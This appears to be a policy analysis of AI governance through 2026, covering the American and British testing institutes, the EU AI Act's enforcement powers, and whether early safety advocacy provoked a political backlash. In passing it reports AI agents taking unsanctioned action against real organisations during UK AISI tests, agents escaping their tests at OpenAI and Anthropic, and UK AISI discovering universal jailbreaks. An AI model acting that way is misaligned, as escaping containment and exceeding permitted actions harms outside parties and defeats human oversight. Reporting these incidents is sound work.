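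The institute did, however, sign more testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024, and after Mythos the institute reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that it also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. The agreements allow tests before and after release. In May the head of Trump's National Economic Council compared a possible compulsory review to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, but Trump's June order only created a voluntary process for companies to give the government early access.

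The centre had meanwhile lost much of its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had discovered he used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST took over temporarily. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the three new agreements, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

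That autumn the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the White House would soften or bury the centre's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

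AP also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too strong. The website of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and the centre helped to assess another Chinese model in July. The restriction may therefore have applied mainly to American models. If so, the public was learning least about the companies that Washington could influence most.

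A statute would have made the centre harder to abolish and might have required it to publish. But it would not necessarily have protected a director whom the secretary could dismiss at will, and Congress would still have had to fund the centre every year.

### The British institute

Britain's institute departed further from its government's earlier policy than the American one did. From 2016 to 2022, British governments preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). In 2018 a House of Lords committee called the technology's real risks "far more mundane" than superintelligence. A 2022 policy paper told regulators to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology.

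ChatGPT weakened the government's confidence in that approach, and Rishi Sunak's ministers responded by setting up the task force that became the AI Safety Institute. They needed no new law, because a department can hire researchers and companies were free to refuse them access. The next government could have closed the institute just as easily, but Labour kept it after winning the election of July 2024. In February 2025 Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

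UK AISI is much larger than its American counterpart. AP puts the American centre's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer puts the American budget at $15 million, because the centre also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to spend over two years. It says UK AISI has more than three times the staff and almost six times as much money, which implies a British budget of a little under $90 million, so the two estimates roughly agree.

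UK AISI began testing models in November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of results. In 2025 the institute also looked for ways round the biological safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It says it found dozens of vulnerabilities, some of which allowed new universal "jailbreaks" that get past a model's refusals. Other governments, companies and universities use its free testing software, Inspect. In 2026 the institute published tests of several leading models, including GPT-6 Astra.

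It also has influence inside government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer reports that it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Leung co-wrote the 2023 white paper, and is one of a few members of a small research field who ended up in a position to test the models they had worried about.

Britain did not regulate frontier developers. Labour had promised to, but Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had yet to act, and they recommended a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI. The institute's success may have made the law easier to put off, since ministers could point to the institute when asked what they were doing about the risk. That is speculation, and the government had other reasons to hesitate, such as its hope that AI would revive the economy.

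The institutes' international network also lasted, but it dropped "safety" from its name. It met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and in Seoul in July 2026 as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In Seoul, officials were still comparing ways to test models.

### The European rules

Changing the EU's AI Act takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments, so no single official can cancel it. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The month before, independent experts had completed a Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

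The code's safety and security chapter sets out much the same measures for developers of the most powerful models as the American state laws do, beginning with a safety framework. CSIS found that the European rules cover more kinds of harm, such as large-scale manipulation, rights violations and environmental damage. The European rules also carry stricter consequences for companies that ignore them.

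For the first year, the European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model or have outside experts test it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

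The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or an order against a frontier developer by late November 2026. That proves little after less than four months, particularly since developers have until August 2027 to make models already on sale in August 2025 comply. But the strongest powers to come out of the period remain untested. A regulator may hesitate to withdraw a popular American model if doing so could start a trade dispute, and a company may prefer to keep a new model out of Europe.

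In December 2024, Leicht made predictions about most of these institutions. He thought Biden's order was in danger, and the American institute's power and reach with it. He saw Britain as an exception, and doubted how far Europe's rules would reach as its role in AI declined. He was right about the order and Britain, and close on the American institute, which kept its agreements with companies but lost influence within its own government. It is too early to judge his prediction about Europe.

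Legal status explains much of why some duties on companies lasted and others didn't. Biden's rested on an executive order and ended with his term, while the EU's are set in legislation and are still in force. Legal status explains much less about the British and American institutes, which had equally weak legal protection. British ministers from both main parties supported theirs. The American institute had enough Republican support to stay open, but not enough to choose its own director.

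### Whether governments could judge the models of 2026

In 2026 Britain had skilled testers but little power over companies. The EU had the powers, but their value would depend on whether its AI Office could hire people able to challenge a company's own account of its model.

The best evidence of the institutes' expertise is how fast they could work. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet published, so the two institutes must have tested the model's hacking skills in less than two weeks. According to UK AISI's summary, K3 trailed the leading American models. A government that began hiring only after Mythos appeared in April could hardly have done this by July.

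Companies have also learned from the institutes. Transformer found that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by the American centre. The Americans had done better before. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said its work with NIST had given it insights into two new vulnerabilities. Transformer's count is imperfect, because companies choose what to report and the American centre may have given its findings to officials in private.

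Staff have moved in both directions between government and the companies. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, joined the American institute in April 2024. He was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, after two presidents and several directors. Kelly, the first director, later joined Anthropic. Burns tried to move from a company into government but lasted less than a week. If the government disqualifies people for having worked at a leading AI company, it excludes many of those who know most about frontier models.

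Pay is another obstacle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that qualified testers could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre needed money to attract talented people for short "tours of duty". Representative Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year, ten times its regular budget. Temporary staff can bring recent knowledge, but they may soften their judgements if they hope to work for the companies afterwards.

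The institutes' expertise has limits, even when they are well funded. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that, during one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It found the problem itself and published an account, but nearly three years of experience had not been enough to keep its agents contained. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told AP that there was still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent made the right booking can miss a serious mistake along the way.

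The early start helped governments judge the models of 2026, especially their hacking skills and the strength of their safeguards, but it gave them no early warning of the year's main accidents, which the companies involved disclosed themselves. The agreements with the American centre focus on models that are about to be released or already have been, so they would not necessarily have let officials see an experiment inside OpenAI.

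### Advice without authority

A sceptic could argue that the two institutes lasted because they bother nobody. They give advice, they can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and neither is known to have stopped a release. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire their own evaluators.

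Most of this is correct. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. The company may want a competent government, but the request is also easy to make because the centre has no power to refuse it anything.

The US government interrupted access to a frontier model in 2026 without relying on the centre. On 12 June it used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with influence over the president, including several business leaders, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks. The centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the test results apparently made little difference. The centre was only marginally involved when the government delayed and then approved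 GPT-5.6.

This changes the sceptic's complaint somewhat. The US government already had crude ways to hold back a model, under trade powers much older than the institutions founded in 2023, but no procedure required anyone to look at the evidence first. However long an institute lasts and however good its tests are, it cannot provide that requirement if it has no role in the decision.

On the other hand, a count of blocked releases would leave out most of the good that testers can do. If UK AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes the flaw, the model is still released, but it is safer. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these flaws the developer would have found by itself, or whether it fixed all of them. But fixing even some of them justifies a cost of less than $100 million a year, which is very little compared with what the companies spend.

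Besides repairs, Leicht wanted the institutes to shape the laws of a second policy window. By November 2026 neither Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law for frontier developers, and the main drafts in Congress drew more on California's statute than on anything the American centre had written.

The centre's work could still matter if a federal bill passes. In mid-November NIST announced a set of practices from the centre for preparing for and responding to incidents during model training and testing, stages that the July disclosures had shown to be dangerous. AI companies are free to ignore these practices unless Congress makes such practices compulsory.

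## Whether early advocacy caused the political backlash

By 2025 an organised opposition to frontier AI regulation was shaping federal policy. Leicht thinks advocates helped create it by demanding too much too soon, while Green-Lowe thinks any serious bill would have provoked it. In the invented example, switching from one view to the other changed which policy was best.

### When the opposition formed

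Journalists first criticized the advocates' funding. In October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed his executive order on AI, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. That December it reported that RAND, a think tank that had received large grants from the same foundation, had helped draft the order. Politico portrayed a hidden influence on policy by a small network that had unusual fears about extinction and ties to leading AI companies.

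In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". California's Assembly had not yet voted on SB 1047, so the fight over that bill was probably not the main reason for the pledge.

Trump kept the promise in January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would be won "by building" rather than by worrying about safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Vance also said people should be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, since the rules may protect those companies from competitors.

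In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared it would block state laws that protect children and musicians.

Leading the Future, the largest industry-funded political committee, began work that August. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the group copied a cryptocurrency committee that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024, and that the group had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. In December, Trump tried to achieve by executive order some of what the Senate had refused. National Law Review says he told officials to flag state laws that distort an AI system's "truthful outputs", burden interstate commerce or raise constitutional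 problems.

### Four explanations

Overreach by advocates, a partisan reversal of Biden's policies, competition with China and corporate spending could each have produced a backlash, and each would have left different evidence.

| If the main cause was | One would expect |
|---|---|
| Overreach by advocates | Opponents single out rules about catastrophic risk, and relent when advocates ask for less |
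| Partisan reversal | Republicans cancel Biden's policies on every subject, then accept similar measures under other names |
| Competition with China | The same officials also keep advanced chips away from China |
| Company money | Policy changes after companies intervene, and in their favour |

Trump's rescission of Biden's AI order looks mostly partisan. He cancelled it in a document that revoked 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda, most of which had nothing to do with AI. His officials then kept some of what the order had started, including government tests of frontier models. Green-Lowe, who was lobbying Congress in 2025, found that Republican staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn Trump's position.

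Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also gave largely partisan reasons in October 2025 when he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. As Tom's Hardware reports, he pointed out that Amodei had endorsed Kamala Harris and called Trump a "feudal warlord", and that Anthropic had hired several Biden officials.

Partisanship does not explain why a short party platform singled out an order on AI. The pledge came just after a promise to end the Biden administration's "crackdown" on cryptocurrency, which suggests that the party had technology investors in mind. Some of those investors disliked even voluntary testing. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press comment from May 2026, quotes the writer Mike Masnick as recalling that Biden's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing drew "howls of protest" from people such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who later backed Trump.

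The clearest evidence of company influence comes from 2026, when a policy can be compared before and after companies objected to it. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have set up voluntary reviews of new models, with no penalties or licences. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Andrew Lee, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony after Silicon Valley objected by phone, through Sacks, in the hours beforehand. The draft had let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order that Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

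Money was less effective with legislators and voters. Leading the Future started after the rescission, the Paris speech and the Senate vote, so its spending cannot have caused any of them, although technology investors had donated to campaigns before. Its best-known success was the June 2026 defeat of Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's RAISE Act. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) says that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while Public First, a rival group funded partly by Anthropic, spent $15 million for him. Because the side that spent less won, it is hard to attribute the result to money.

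The two groups' records in November don't show much either. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 of them won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that most of the money the AI and cryptocurrency committees spent in competitive races went to losers. Candidates who win may also support policies the donors oppose. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose.

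Competition with China doesn't explain the backlash well, given the timing and the administration's policies. DeepSeek's R1, which made Chinese AI look much closer to American AI, appeared six months after the platform. In December 2025, the month of the order against state laws, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for this for months. A government chiefly worried about Chinese AI would probably have regulated less at home and sold China fewer chips. Some officials argued that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, so their concern about China may have been sincere. But the rivalry seems to have served more as an argument against regulation than as the reason for opposing it.

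The evidence that overreach caused the backlash is mixed. Sacks called Anthropic "principally responsible" for what he saw as a frenzy of state regulation, blaming advocates of frontier rules. But the moratorium covered state AI laws in general, and the example of a harmful state law in Trump's December order was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which addresses a present harm.

Opponents also did not relent much when advocates asked for less. The RAISE Act was far milder than SB 1047, but Leading the Future still targeted its author as a warning to others, as Green-Lowe would expect. Leicht could answer that the opponents of 2024 had stayed organised, as he had predicted. Testing one account against the other would require a place where nobody had tried a strict law early. Britain comes closest, since it founded an institute, passed no frontier law and saw no comparable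 backlash. This supports Leicht, but Britain also has a much smaller AI industry that could object.

A Republican president would probably have cancelled Biden's order whatever advocates had said in 2023, and companies would probably have fought state laws whenever states began to pass them. Advocates may be more to blame for how broad the opposition was, because SB 1047 drew opposition from start-ups and open-source developers it would hardly have affected. The record is closer to the invented case in which any law provokes a backlash than to the one in which only an early law does.

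### The warnings about biological weapons

Leicht's most specific charge is that exaggerated warnings about biological weapons damaged advocates' credibility. If he is right, officials should have lost interest in the subject, or at least in the people who raised it.

They remained interested in the subject. The Trump administration kept the American institute's biological tests and ordered a new framework for screening synthetic DNA. In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* lists biological weapons among the dangers the agency would look for, alongside cyber, chemical and radiological threats.

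The effect on trust in the advocates themselves is harder to determine. An official can take biological risk seriously and still think advocates oversold it in 2023. The members of Congress who called SB 1047's dangers "hypothetical" may have thought this, or they may never have believed the warnings. Sacks complained about fear-mongering, but his reported reasons concern Anthropic's politics rather than a failed forecast about pathogens.

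Interviews with officials who believed the warnings in 2023 and felt misled by 2025 would be good evidence for Leicht's claim, but nobody seems to have published any. He worked in policy and may have heard such complaints in private. The claim is plausible, but any loss of trust was too small or too narrow to push biology off the government's agenda.

### Elites before the public

Leicht also blames the decision to persuade officials before voters. In February 2025, Leicht wrote that the movement's organisations, leaders and style of argument had grown out of that decision and would be hard to change.

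The advocates' decision to work through fellowships and think tanks had visible drawbacks. Without it, Politico could not have written about a hidden network. It also meant that once power changed hands, few politicians had a reason to defend what the advocates had won. Leicht noticed that hardly any Democrats replied to Vance's speech or tried to protect the US AI Safety Institute.

Voters were already uneasy, though. In August 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 38% in December 2022. But voters did not treat AI as a priority. Leicht pointed out that opponents of regulation could connect their case to things voters did care about, such as economic growth, less bureaucracy and American supremacy.

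A public campaign in 2023 would therefore have had to make people care more about AI. Green-Lowe estimates that a mass movement takes three years to build. By that estimate, a campaign begun in mid-2023 would have matured in mid-2026, just as the worst incidents came to light, though advocates could not have foreseen that timing. Talking to Sunak helped to produce an institute within months, so it is hard to call the elite approach a mistake for the first year. The stronger complaint is that advocates did so little besides talk to elites.

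The defeat of the moratorium shows that they had lacked the backing of constituents. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium, but senators also heard from governors, musicians and child-protection groups, who had that backing and mostly wanted to keep laws unrelated to extinction. Leicht had counted such alliances among his "poisoned wins", but in July 2025 one of them preserved the state power that allowed SB 53 to pass two months later.

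### What changed in 2026

Trump's officials changed course in the spring of 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Week cites three reasons from The Verge: Mythos "spooked the national security apparatus", other countries began writing their own rules, and Sacks left his post in March. The last reason suggests the earlier policy had depended a good deal on one adviser, though his phone calls in May suggest he still had influence after he left.

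The new policy was erratic. The June ban on foreigners' use of Mythos and Fable led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the ban by raising concerns with the White House. The government lifted the ban after a cyber review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

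PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by then some people in the industry were longing for regulation like Biden's. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, who opposes such regulation, as saying that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic". If he was right, part of the reversal was as partisan as the earlier backlash.

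On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump had now publicly accepted that the most powerful models need outside checks, but he still had not asked Congress to require them.

Voters' views of AI changed more than the White House's did. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit.

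Much of the backlash was about data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities, including most Republicans, did not want one in their community. But data centres were not the most important issue, and Republicans still predominantly voted Republican. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats. The people who opposed data centres were also the ones who expected AI to do more harm than good, so local complaints and wider fears were at least connected.

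The industry's committees noticed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of their spending for The Intercept, found that the two biggest networks put $50.7 million into the primaries and then largely stopped, according to HR NEWS. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested about the campaign against Bores.

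### Leicht's forecast about the Democrats

Leicht doubted that Democrats would make AI safety a priority, and was partly right about their 2026 campaigns. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas won by campaigning against data centres, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a party running mainly against technology companies and their billionaires. But Manny Rutinel won a House seat in Colorado after making his work on state AI laws central to his campaign, and Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech.

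What Democrats did after they won makes the forecast look worse. In November, House Democrats elected Ted Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He is a sponsor of a bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, the duty that California dropped after SB 1047. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1", according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

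The demand came from one member and was not the party's programme. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

The election also strengthened the states' position on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In February 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported, Scott Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to pass no rules and tell the states to pass none either. Lieu had said in December 2025 that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress set a reasonable standard, but after the election he said he would reject any bill that stopped states from going further. Industry will now have to offer more in return for a single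 national rule, though it does not need a new law to keep the federal government from regulating.

On 19 November three representatives started the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will write and support AI safety bills and call in experts after serious incidents. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, and so is one of its three chairs, Nathaniel Moran of Texas (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Joining a caucus doesn't commit anyone to vote a particular way, but these eight Republicans put their names to a cause that their party's platform had treated as left-wing two years earlier. Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, two of the Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, also joined.

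### Whether credibility was spent

*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), the caucus's founding statement, gives some idea of what persuaded its members. It cites the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that got out of their tests. Don Beyer, one of the chairs, adds "growing warnings from leaders and researchers" at AI companies. None of the chairs mentions the 2023 proposals.

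Events therefore seem to have persuaded people more than advocacy did, and the agents would have escaped regardless of what advocates had said three years earlier. Earlier warnings may still have helped people interpret what happened. The statement names misuse and "loss of control over advanced systems" as separate dangers, as Anderljung and colleagues and the Bletchley Declaration had done. After an accident, people are also more likely to believe someone who publicly predicted it, if they remember the prediction.

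Leicht described credibility as something the whole movement could use up, but in 2026 it depended more on who was listening. The White House reportedly dismissed Collin Burns over his past at Anthropic in the same month that Anthropic's model alarmed White House security officials. It believed the warning but distrusted the people who gave it. Hendrix reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the June ban on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". If LeCun is right, the warnings were still believed enough to lead to a ban, which is nearly the opposite of what Leicht feared.

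Voters and Democrats do not seem to have held the early advocacy against anyone. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House with Public First's help. Bores lost his primary, but after the election he told reporters that an alliance with the worst of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign".

The recovery has two weaknesses. It came only after models had broken into other companies' computers, which is too late for dangers that take years to prepare for. And many of the voters behind it were angry about data centres, a problem that Congress can address without regulating frontier developers. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).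 By then, the FRONTIER Act had not reached a vote in either house.
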